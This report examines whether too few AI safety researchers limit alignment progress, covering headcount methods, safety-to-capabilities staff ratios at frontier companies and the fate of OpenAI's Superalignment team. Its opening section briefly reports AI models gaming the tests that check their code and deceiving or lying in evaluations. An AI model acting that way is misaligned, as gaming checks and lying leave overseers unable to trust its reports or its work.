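# The supply of AI safety researchers and the pace of alignment progress

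## What it means for researcher supply to limit alignment progress

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It is the core of technical safety research, which also includes monitoring and containing systems that might misbehave. Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. Many people in the safety field believe that alignment advances slowly because too few trained researchers work on it, while capabilities research has far more people and money. Funders and people choosing careers act on this claim, although it is harder to test than it seems.

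*Alignment is not solved* lists cases of misbehaviour in earlier models that companies had trained heavily with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful outputs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. An alignment researcher might ask why training produces such behaviour, build a test that catches it, and try to train it away. A capabilities researcher might look for a way to train the same model to solve harder programming problems. Their daily work is similar. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe one cycle for both, in which researchers choose ideas, design experiments, run them and analyse the results.

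Some work belongs to both kinds. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is safer in one respect and also a better product. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests sorting such cases by whether the work improves the balance between safety and capabilities or only raises both together. Its example of work that improves the balance is anomaly detection, the spotting of unusual inputs, which researchers can improve without raising a model's general abilities much. Labels are a poor guide because, according to *Safetywashing* (2024), people often assume that research from safety teams or famous safety researchers is safety research, and grant applicants have a reason to describe capabilities work in safety terms.

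Jobs can be just as mixed. MATS Research, which runs a months-long, paid and mentored research fellowship, describes company engineers who turn safety ideas into production systems. They have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or at following instructions. Anyone counting safety researchers has to decide whether such an engineer counts as one, as half of one or not at all, and the total depends on that decision.

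### Who does the research, and why its pace matters

Frontier capabilities research happens mostly inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies employ safety teams, but safety research also happens in universities, nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates new models and the risks they pose, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from all these kinds of organization, across 13 countries. The stated purpose of the meeting behind it was to drive investment in safety research "so that it keeps pace with capabilities advancement".

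People who worry about advanced AI want alignment to keep pace with capabilities because they expect mistakes with a weak system to do little harm, while mistakes with a system more capable than its overseers may be impossible to undo. They therefore care whether adequate safety methods for a given level of capability exist by the time somebody builds a system at that level. Even steady progress can produce those methods too late. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but concludes that the improvement is still too small for the higher stakes.

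Fast capabilities progress also directly reduces the time safety researchers have with each generation of models, which they study and use as tools. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, systems at each level serve safety research for half as long (six months instead of twelve, for example) before better ones replace them. A doubling is realistic. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) relayed an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before.

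### Three versions of the claim

"There are not enough alignment researchers" can mean at least three things:

1. **Too few in total.** More people of the kinds the field already has would speed up alignment.
2. **Too few of the right kind.** The field has enough willing people but lacks some particular sort, usually senior researchers, meaning those who can set a research direction and supervise others without close guidance.
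3. **Too few relative to capabilities.** Whatever safety researchers achieve, a much larger workforce on the other side moves the target faster.

People slide between these in conversation, and the evidence for one is often worthless for another.

Showing that the total number of safety researchers is too small requires a count in full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount split among part-timers) and evidence that more people would find useful work. A backlog of worthwhile projects that have money, compute and a willing supervisor but nobody to carry them out would be good evidence.

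Testing the claim that the field has the wrong mix of researchers requires figures split by seniority and skill, such as how long senior posts stay open compared with junior ones, how many juniors each senior researcher supervises, and what people do after finishing a fellowship. Total headcount matters little here, because a field could double it by hiring recent graduates and make a shortage of supervisors worse.

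Comparing safety with capabilities requires counting the researchers on each side under one definition, repeating the counts over time, and measuring how fast each side advances. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 20,000 on capabilities (invented numbers). If safety grows by 20% in a year and capabilities by 40%, safety gains 200 researchers, but the ratio falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 23. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, made this relative complaint when she described her organisation and others like it as "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development", in a statement reproduced in *The situation we are in*. Slowing capabilities down would be a remedy that requires no hiring. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that heads of frontier companies called for such a slowdown in September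 2026.

### Inputs, and a test for the limiting one

Alignment progress depends on several inputs used together. It takes researchers' hours and supervision from senior researchers, who also bring research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth the time. Experiments need compute (time on specialised chips), and many also need model access, since an outsider cannot examine the inner workings of a model that its developer keeps private. MATS Research holds that nobody outside a frontier company can study the work of putting safety methods into production. Money buys most of these inputs, but at very different speeds. A grant can pay for compute or a junior salary fairly quickly, but it cannot produce an experienced supervisor in a year.

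In symbols, let

$$Y = F(R, S, C, A)$$

where $Y$ is alignment progress in a year, $R$ the number of researchers who need supervision, $S$ the supervision available, $C$ compute and $A$ model access. The limiting factor is the input of which a little more would raise $Y$ most, with the other inputs held fixed. For researcher supply, the test is then: would 10% more researchers, with all else fixed, raise progress noticeably?

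Whether the supply of junior researchers limits progress can depend on how many senior researchers are available to supervise them. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each able to supervise four juniors, and juniors without a supervisor get little done. If the field has 500 juniors, 100 of them already lack a supervisor, so 10% more juniors would add 50 more unsupervised people and barely increase progress. Ten more senior researchers would allow 40 of the unsupervised juniors to do productive work. If the field instead has 300 juniors, the senior researchers can supervise 100 more, so 10% more juniors would yield about 10% more junior research.

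In practice, inputs can partly substitute for one another, so a junior researcher with a weak supervisor and plenty of compute still gets something done. A common way to model this is to let progress vary as $R^a$, where $R$ is the number of researchers and $a$ is between 0 and 1. Ten percent more researchers then multiplies progress by $1.1^a$. With $a = 0.7$ the gain is about 7%, which most people would call noticeable, and with $a = 0.1$ it is about 1%, which is too small to detect. The dispute over researcher supply is in effect about how large $a$ is compared with the corresponding exponents for supervision, compute and access.

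The test is easy to misapply in two ways. First, adding 10% more researchers with the field's present mix of seniority also adds 10% more supervisors, so supervision does not stay fixed. Running the test once with only people who need supervision and again with only senior researchers separates the two effects. Second, the input that limits progress is not necessarily the best one to buy next, because 10% more compute and 10% more people may have very different prices. A funder who allocates well will push the return on the last dollar toward the same level for every input, at least among those that money can buy quickly.

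Time matters as well, and for that one needs stock and flow. The stock is the number of researchers at one moment; the flow is the number who join or leave in a year. Take a stock of 1,000, with 200 people joining and 100 leaving each year. If training programmes raise the intake by 10%, the field gets 20 extra people, which is 2% of the stock. A "10% increase in new researchers" is thus a long way from the 10% in the test. (Some of those 20 will be supervisors in a few years, so the long-run effect may be larger.)

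Moves between employers, such as the move from Anthropic to METR that Benton (2026) announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, do not change the total number of safety researchers. But they can affect how many new researchers enter the field later. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that companies are drawing professors and students out of universities, and a professor who leaves is no longer there to train the next cohort.

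### Why vacancies, headcounts and ratios do not settle it

The usual evidence for a shortage is an employer who cannot fill posts, and METR is a strong example. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview, Barnes said that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but was held back by a lack of talent, even with salaries of up to $503,000. This is decent evidence that people who meet METR's hiring bar are scarce. It does not show whether the field is short of people in general or only of people who meet that bar, or whether the bar is in the right place.

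Jobs can also stay unfilled for reasons that have little to do with supply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* includes the complaint that recruitment often falls to staff without expertise in it, who are unsure what a good candidate looks like and so avoid risk and favour people they already know. MATS Research found that organisations short of supervisors accept only candidates who need very little supervision. Additional researchers might also be useful where there is no vacancy. Some of the larger organisations in MATS's interviews had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal caps on headcount.

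On its own, a small headcount is even weaker evidence that researcher supply limits progress, because nobody knows how many researchers alignment requires. Progress in a small field might instead be limited by a lack of compute or of better ideas.

Low ratios of safety to capabilities researchers have the same defect, and they also depend on who is counted. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, estimated roughly 300 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, but it counted everyone in machine learning, including many people whose work had nothing to do with frontier systems. Safety also doesn't need one researcher for each capabilities researcher, because safety researchers can use tools and models that capabilities researchers build. A lopsided ratio is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show what the next safety researcher would achieve.

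### The rival views

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic give the plainest recent statement that a shortage of people limits alignment progress. They write that progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they had far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. They were introducing AI agents that do alignment research, so they had a reason to emphasize the shortage. They also worked at a company with unusual access to compute and frontier models, where one would expect people to be the scarce input. In the same post, they expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations good enough for the agents to optimize against.

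Others put the limit elsewhere. After 23 interviews across the field in late 2025, MATS Research identified supervision as the limit. The argument for compute draws on *The Sweet Lesson*, which proposes that the best safety methods are those that improve with more compute. That proposal is about which methods to develop, so by itself it is weak evidence that compute limits the field today. Money seems less likely to be the limit than it once did. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says a single funder is expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, and that there are too few people to give the money away well.

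Wen and colleagues have more research directions than they can use, while MATS Research suggests that people who set new research agendas may be more valuable than additional people working on existing ones. Although these sources seem to conflict about whether ideas are scarce, both can be right, because a field can have many experiments left to run within known approaches and still lack new approaches.

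Company priorities limit progress in a different way, because managers decide how much of every other input goes to safety. Benton, a co-author of the Anthropic post on automated research, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. If he is right, a larger supply of researchers would do little inside companies that decline to hire them or give them compute. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* similarly argues that the main obstacle to automated alignment research is institutional capacity rather than the intelligence of the AI systems. Casper and Mindermann add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, developers were unwilling to apply what researchers already knew, and faster research would not have changed that.

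Judging between these views starts with counting safety researchers and comparing their number with that of capabilities staff, then tracking trainees into jobs to find where hiring stalls. Those figures make it possible to estimate how much one more researcher adds. The last step is to assess how much AI tools and agents change that estimate, and whether they speed up safety research more or less than capabilities research.

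## How to count the people working on AI safety

Depending on the definition, the AI safety field consists of a handful of research groups or nearly 10,000 people, so anyone using a headcount needs to know how it was made. The usual method has five steps: define the work, list the organisations that do it, estimate what share of each organisation's staff works on safety, remove duplicates, and state a range. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) took most of these steps for 70 technical organisations and published every row, so readers can check the result line by line.

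### From a definition to a range

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) set out unusually clear rules for whom to count. Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who work directly on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Hilton excluded people still training for such work, engineers building systems that safety researchers might use but that have another main purpose, and time spent on other harms from AI.

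A narrower definition gives a much smaller field. *PSA*, a short post from June 2026, counts only direct attempts to work out how to align superintelligent AI. It names the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. It excludes evaluations of dangerous capabilities, methods for containing untrustworthy models and most work on today's systems. One commenter objected that techniques for today's systems will probably remain important for stronger ones, and estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". Better data on who works where would not settle this disagreement, which is about which work will help with superintelligence.

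The team page alone isn't enough to estimate what share of an organisation's staff work on safety. If an organisation employs 40 people, of whom 10 work on safety full-time and 6 half-time, it adds 13 full-time equivalents (FTEs) to the total. Counting everyone on its website would give about three times as many. People can also be counted twice, because a doctoral student on a fellowship, or a company researcher who mentors fellows, can appear on two team pages. When McAleese first counted the field, in 2022, a reader found that four or five of the leading forum authors in the draft were already counted under their employers.

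For the range, Hilton's calculation is a good model. Hilton estimated technical FTEs in three ways and got 196, 580 and 267, each with a wide range of its own (the 580 came with a range of 125 to 1,848). Estimates like these differ by multiples, so Hilton combined them with a geometric mean, here the cube root of their product:

$$\sqrt[3]{196 \times 580 \times 267} \approx 312$$

The ordinary mean would be higher, at 348, because it gives the outlier more weight. The three estimates for governance and strategy were 151, 100 and 81, which have a geometric mean of about 107. Adding this to the earlier geometric mean gives roughly 420. Hilton reported 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000.

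One of Hilton's three estimates was a lightly edited version of McAleese's 2022 count, so their agreement on about 400 people is weaker confirmation than it looks. 80,000 Hours had published a figure of 300 until December 2022. Hilton warned that the change to 400 reflected a better estimate rather than new researchers, so plotting the two figures would falsely show the field growing by a third.

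### McAleese's counts of 2022 and 2025

In 2022, McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The September 2025 count included 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations still active, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs. McAleese rounded these figures to 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in all.

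McAleese found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research assistant, and then visited their websites. McAleese estimated each organisation's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, and called the final number an intuitive guess. This is a reasonable way to get the order of magnitude, but an organisation listed with 10 FTEs could easily have 6 or 18.

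Apart Research, which runs hackathons and other programmes that bring people into safety research, appeared twice in the original table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. After a reader pointed this out, McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30. The original rows add up to 649 FTEs, not the printed 645. The corrected rows add up to 629, or 604 without three groups whose technical work ended in 2024. The post still gives the number of organisations as 70, though the corrected table has 69 rows. The revised non-technical total is 500 FTEs at 49 organisations.

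Several rows include people who mostly do something other than research. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) classes Apart, MATS, Constellation, LISA and PIBBSS as field-building organisations, which mainly train, house or connect researchers. Kidd helps run MATS and knows these organisations well. Their rows total 83 FTEs. A Harvard student group and Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress, add 5 each. Epoch AI also appears in the non-technical table with 20. Some of these people surely do safety research, so removing all of them gives a deliberately strict total.

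Other rows are probably too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, where the table has 10. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40, where the table has 30. The largest correction may be for people missing from the list altogether. One commenter noticed that the 2025 count also has higher figures for past years, with over 100 technical researchers in 2016, where the 2022 count had under 50. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who were already in the field, the true figure today is probably 50% to 100% higher than the 2025 count.

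| Technical FTEs, September 2025 | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, without field-building, the student group and Epoch AI | 604 − 83 − 5 − 5 | 511 |
| Corrected table | 629 − 25 | 604 |
| With readers' figures for two rows | 604 + 8 + 10 | 622 |
| If the true figure is 50% higher | 604 × 1.5 | 906 |
| If the true figure is 100% higher | 604 × 2 | 1,208 |

The commenter's factor is somewhat doubtful because, as McAleese replied, the two counts estimate past staff numbers differently. In the 2022 count, an organisation starts small and grows steadily to its current size. In the 2025 count, it has today's staff in every year since its founding, which raises the figures for early years even if no additional people are found. The upward revisions therefore only partly reflect people McAleese had missed.

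A range of roughly 500 to 1,200 technical FTEs seems fair. Under a definition like McAleese's, the true number is probably above 604, because readers who knew the technical field mostly reported omissions.

Complaints about the non-technical table were mostly that it counted too many people. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs in the table, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would leave about 6. In 2022 a reader went through the draft list of non-technical organisations and cut its total from 93 to about 55. The figure of 500 non-technical FTEs is therefore much less reliable than the figure of 600 technical FTEs, and the combined total of 1,100 hides this difference.

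### How fast the field grows

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the yearly figures for technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year. The doubling from 300 to 600 in three years implies growth of about 26% a year, since $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$.

Neither figure measures hiring accurately. The fitted curve understates growth because it starts too high. It is based on the assumption that Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The model estimates about 50 FTEs worldwide in 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30.

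The three-year comparison has a different problem because it uses two different lists. The 2025 list is longer and includes groups that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, which exaggerates growth. However, the 2022 total included roughly 80 independent researchers, other academics and trainees, and the 2025 table has almost no rows for them, which hides some growth. It's hard to tell which effect is larger.

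McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the new count of 604. This gap is weak evidence about the growth rate, because it comes mostly from the model's starting level. The model already had the field growing by 28% a year, faster than either of the newer growth figures, and at that rate 300 people in 2022 would have become about 630 by 2025. But the model's fitted curve was well below 300 in 2022 (about 230, working backwards from 484).

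Kidd puts growth in research talent working in the field at 25% a year but doesn't give a method. A working figure of 20% to 30% seems safe. At that rate, the 604 FTEs of September 2025 would have grown to about 760 to 840 by December 2026.

This has to be an extrapolation, because nobody seems to have repeated the organisation-by-organisation count in 2026. The headcounts from that year are less precise. The comments on *PSA* put the number at a "few hundred", and Olson's (2026) newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

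### Academics and Chinese groups outside the list

The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI also raised a more basic objection, that McAleese had counted people at self-described AI safety organisations, while many safety researchers work elsewhere, especially in universities. McAleese agreed that the number was only a proxy for the size of the field. It would leave out, for example, a language-model researcher who divides the week between general benchmarks and new alignment methods, and McAleese considered adding an "other" category for such people. The critic replied that the table also misses people who work almost entirely on safety but don't use the label.

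McAleese had already guessed, in reply to a forum question from Vaipan, that the number of academics in AI safety had grown faster than the number of people at new organisations, and that the total could therefore be much higher than the usual estimates.

Conference papers support that guess. A public tally that used a language model to classify papers at three leading machine-learning conferences found 999 safety papers at the two that had taken place by mid-2026. These made up 8.3% of all accepted papers, up from 0.3% in 2019. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable full text had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The tally's own estimate is that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, far too few to account for the rest. Most people who write safety papers for these conferences are probably not in McAleese's table.

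China is the clearest gap. The technical table has one Chinese group, at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 FTEs. The critic named a Beijing institute with "AI safety" in its web address that was missing from the technical list. Research articles give a rough idea of the size of the omission. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks publications worldwide, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that 12% of safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023 had authors at Chinese institutions.

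If China also had 12% of FTEs, the 594 FTEs elsewhere would be 88% of a total of 675, and China would have about 80 instead of 10. This estimate could be too high, because ETO uses a very broad definition of safety and one article can have authors in several countries. It could also be too low, because the data leave out everything published only in Chinese. Someone making a new count would do better to search in Chinese and ask researchers in China which groups are missing.

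How many academics to add depends mainly on how much of their work one considers relevant. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, started from 84,000 to 103,000 academics who work on AI and multiplied by a relevant share. With slightly simpler notation, that share is

$$r = l\,(c\,o + s)$$

where $c$ is the share of academic AI research that goes into capabilities, $o$ the part of this that also makes present systems safer, $s$ the share that goes directly into the safety of present systems, and $l$ the part of such safety work that carries over to much more advanced AI.

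With 90,000 academics and the invented values $c = 0.9$, $o = 0.1$, $s = 0.05$ and $l = 0.1$, $r$ is 1.4%, or 1,260 people. Leech also assumed that their work is 80% less useful than dedicated researchers' work, which makes them equivalent to about 250 dedicated researchers. If $l$ is 2% instead of 10%, that number falls to 50. Nobody has measured $l$, and Leech warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs.

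Commenters mostly objected to the discount on academics' work. One thought that alignment probably needs people who focus on it, and guessed that the dedicated field had done about 70% of the work by value, which implies a discount well above 80%. Another said it would be odd to stop calling animal welfare neglected just because many academics study animals. These are good objections, but they concern how useful the academics' work is, not how many academics there are. It is better to count the people first and put any discount in a separate column, where others can replace it with their own.

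### Counting authors, profiles and community members

Counting authors does not require a list of organisations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers with 20,690 authors, of whom 9,634 had written only papers that matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords.

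A count of nearly 10,000 safety researchers based on this set of papers would be badly misleading, because only 1,233 of the 9,634 people in it had two or more papers. The other 87% appear once in six years, and many may be students who helped with one project or specialists in something else.

The stricter figure of 1,233 is also flawed, because it probably leaves out many of the most active safety researchers. A single ethics keyword in any of an author's papers moves that author from the safety group to a mixed one, and this is more likely to happen the more someone publishes. Mixed authors make up 18% of all authors but 51% of those with at least two papers.

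Converting authors to FTEs requires knowing how much of their time they spend on safety. Suppose the 1,233 spend half their time on it, and the 2,328 mixed authors with two or more papers spend a quarter. That gives about 1,200 FTEs. These shares are invented, so the match with the top of the range for McAleese's table isn't evidence for either estimate. Some authors from 2020 have since left the field, and counting conference papers leaves out researchers who publish only in blog posts or company reports, or not at all.

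Paper counts are more useful for measuring trends, if the same classifier is used for every year. According to ETO, the number of safety-related articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year. AI research as a whole also grew, and safety still made up only about 2% of it.

Counting profile tags is a quick alternative, but it measures growth poorly. In 2022 McAleese found 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", and by 2025 there were over 300. That is growth of 88% a year, whereas McAleese puts the growth of non-technical FTEs at about 30%. Researchers add a tag when a label becomes popular, and they can do so without changing what they work on. Tags are still useful for finding people a list has missed.

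One can also count researchers by starting with a community and filtering it. Leech made a second estimate by starting with all members of effective altruism, the movement from which much of the safety field grew, and filtering by interest in AI risk, direct work on it and share of time spent. By one estimate, about 450 of roughly 2,000 highly engaged members worked on AI safety in 2021. Survey respondents can report their seniority and working time, which team pages rarely list, but a survey of this community misses largely the same academics and Chinese researchers that McAleese's list does.

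80,000 Hours wrote more recently that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. This figure counts people rather than FTEs, and it includes those working on the misuse of AI to seize power as well as on the loss of control over AI. It is compatible with McAleese's 1,100 and doesn't show that the field has tripled.

None of these methods directly reveals how many people are missing from every list. Ecologists estimate animal populations by comparing two samples, and the same trick works here. If one list has $n_1$ names, another has $n_2$, and $m$ names appear on both, the estimated total is

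$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If team pages list 600 people, conference papers list 500, and 200 people are on both lists (invented numbers), the formula gives an estimate of 1,500 people, although the two lists together contain only 900. The formula assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Company researchers who rarely publish would violate that assumption and make the estimate too high.

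### Which count to use

A funder or job seeker who wants to know who employs safety researchers needs a list of organisations, with training and office staff in separate rows. A rough range like Hilton's is enough to decide whether the field is neglected at all. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and judged that even the difference between 300 and 400 people would hardly change anyone's decision.

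Growth is harder to measure, because people added when a list improves look like new researchers. Recounting past years with the new list corrects for this, and archived team pages can replace guesses about past staff. Papers are the best available evidence of how safety research has spread through universities and across countries, but the number of authors is not the number of full-time researchers.

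None of these counts separates senior researchers from people who need supervision. A survey of the organisations already in McAleese's table could provide that split, and it would probably do more to settle the dispute over researcher supply than finding another fifty organisations.

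## How to estimate the ratio of safety to capabilities staff

Testing whether safety has too few people relative to capabilities requires counting the staff in both fields by the same rules. Frontier companies are the best place to do this, since their safety and capabilities staff work on the same models. But even for one company on one day, the ratio can be 1 in 2 or 1 in 35, depending on who is counted.

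### Choosing whom to compare

The narrowest numerator contains only alignment researchers, including those who work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Wider ones add staff who reduce risk from AI in other ways, by testing models for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, protecting models from theft or working on policy. But a company that did no alignment research would still need security engineers, so counting them overstates its work on alignment. If the question is about alignment progress, it is better to count only alignment researchers and evaluators who study misbehaviour, and to put everyone else in separate rows.

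Total employees is the easiest denominator to find and the least informative. It includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so safety's share falls whenever the company hires more salespeople, even if the balance of safety and capabilities research stays the same. Technical staff is somewhat better, but it includes engineers who help clients deploy AI, and they make models neither safer nor more capable. Epoch AI, a research group, noticed an increase concentrated in these roles when it studied AI companies' job postings. Capabilities researchers are the right denominator for comparing how fast safety and capabilities research progress, but they are also the hardest group to count from outside.

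An estimate should count people who do both safety and capabilities work partly in each group, because counting them in full in both pushes the ratio toward 1 to 1.

### Anthropic under six definitions

The best recent headcount is for Anthropic, because it had to describe its business to investors when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the filing's headcount of about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

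Revenue gives a quick check on that number. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, which for 5,300 people comes to about $35 billion. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That leaves about $1.7 billion for the last quarter of 2025, which is plausible for a company growing this fast. (All these figures come from Anthropic, so the check only catches copying errors.)

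The table divides two possible numerators by three possible denominators. All of these figures except the 5,300 are invented to show how much the ratio depends on the definition.

| Safety staff as a percentage of: | 1,000 capabilities researchers (invented) | 3,000 technical staff (invented) | 5,300 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 alignment researchers (invented) | 15% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 500 people, adding evaluation, safeguards, security and policy (invented) | 50% | 17% | 9.4% |

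The highest result is almost 18 times the lowest. A critic could say that 1 employee in 35 works on alignment, the company could reply that it has one safety employee for every two capabilities researchers, and both would be correct. Anyone who quotes a ratio should therefore name the two groups it compares.

Dates matter almost as much when a company is growing this fast. It went from 940 to 5,300 people in 21 months, an average growth of 8.6% a month. If the safety staff grow at the same pace, dividing a six-month-old count of safety staff by today's total headcount gives a share about 40% too low.

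With this growth, Anthropic would have needed 5.6 times as many safety staff in September 2026 as at the end of 2024 to keep their share of employees constant. The safety field as a whole, growing at 20% to 30% a year, would have become only about 1.5 times as large over that period. This doesn't prove that the ratio of safety to capabilities staff at Anthropic fell, because the company may have hired safety researchers much faster than the field grew, and many of its other recruits surely don't do capabilities research.

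### Testing the outside estimates

In a 2025 count of the field, McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. McAleese based the estimates, which covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, on the companies' research agendas and publications, and acknowledged that they could be too low.

A count from March 2026 is much higher. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. McAleese's figure for those two is 70.

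Growth between the two counts can explain only a little of the gap. Even if all three companies in McAleese's table had grown as fast as Anthropic during those six months, their 85 FTEs would have become about 140, compared with Olson's 373. The rest of the gap must come from different definitions and from people McAleese missed. Mentat fairly criticizes Olson for not defining safety work. Olson's count probably includes many people who build safeguards or enforce usage rules, especially at OpenAI, where the two counts differ by a factor of 13.

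The 85 therefore look like a low estimate of technical safety researchers, and the 373 like a rough count of people with safety jobs of any kind. Replacing 85 with 373 in the field-wide count would raise its technical total from 604 to about 890, though some of the added people wouldn't be technical researchers.

Neither count directly gives a ratio of safety staff to capabilities researchers. Suppose a third of the 11,000 employees, or about 3,700, do capabilities research (an invented share). Olson's figure then gives one safety employee for every 10 capabilities researchers, and McAleese's gives one for every 43. Both ratios are far below the 300 to 1 estimated in 2023 for machine learning as a whole.

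OpenAI's hiring plans suggest how fast these ratios could change. Two days after Olson's column, news came out that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post critical of the companies. The new jobs would be in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI would need nearly 200 more safety staff to keep their share of its workforce at the March level.

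### What companies promise to spend on safety

Headcounts leave out money and compute, so companies' written promises are also useful. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, companies should give the people responsible for serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares this provision with the companies' own safety frameworks. The table combines clauses from the code and the frameworks with the two outside counts and one older promise by OpenAI.

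| Company | Safety FTEs, McAleese, September 2025 | Safety staff, Olson, March 2026 | Resources promised to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | about 170, together with Google DeepMind | A senior officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | included in the 170 | Responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels" |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 | In 2023, 20% of the compute it had secured by then |
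| Meta | 5 | not counted | "Sufficient" people, money and compute for its Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | not listed | two or three | Designated owners for particular risks |

Of these promises, only OpenAI's contains a number. Nobody outside Anthropic or Meta can check whether resources are "sufficient", and a company could keep such a promise with ten people or with a thousand. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, but it could meet that duty with almost any number of safety researchers.

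Compute deserves particular attention because it costs more than people. In the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure. If safety has a share $p$ of the personnel costs and a share $q$ of the compute costs, its share of the two combined is

$$\frac{3.152\,p + 8.945\,q}{3.152 + 8.945}$$

If $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 1% (both invented), safety gets 2% of the spending. If $q$ is 20% instead, safety gets 16% with the same staff. The compute bill includes the cost of serving customers, so an estimate of research spending alone should exclude that cost.

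### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, so the promised compute would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. If the total doubled every year (again an invented rate), 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

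The team's share of the staff was always much smaller than 20%. OpenAI had 770 employees in 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, gives about 30 safety researchers for 2024. That would be 4% of the 2023 staff, and a smaller share of the 2024 staff because OpenAI had grown. A group with 4% of the people and 20% of the compute has about five times the average compute per person, so if OpenAI had kept its promise, a headcount would have badly understated the effort.

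In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members into its other research.

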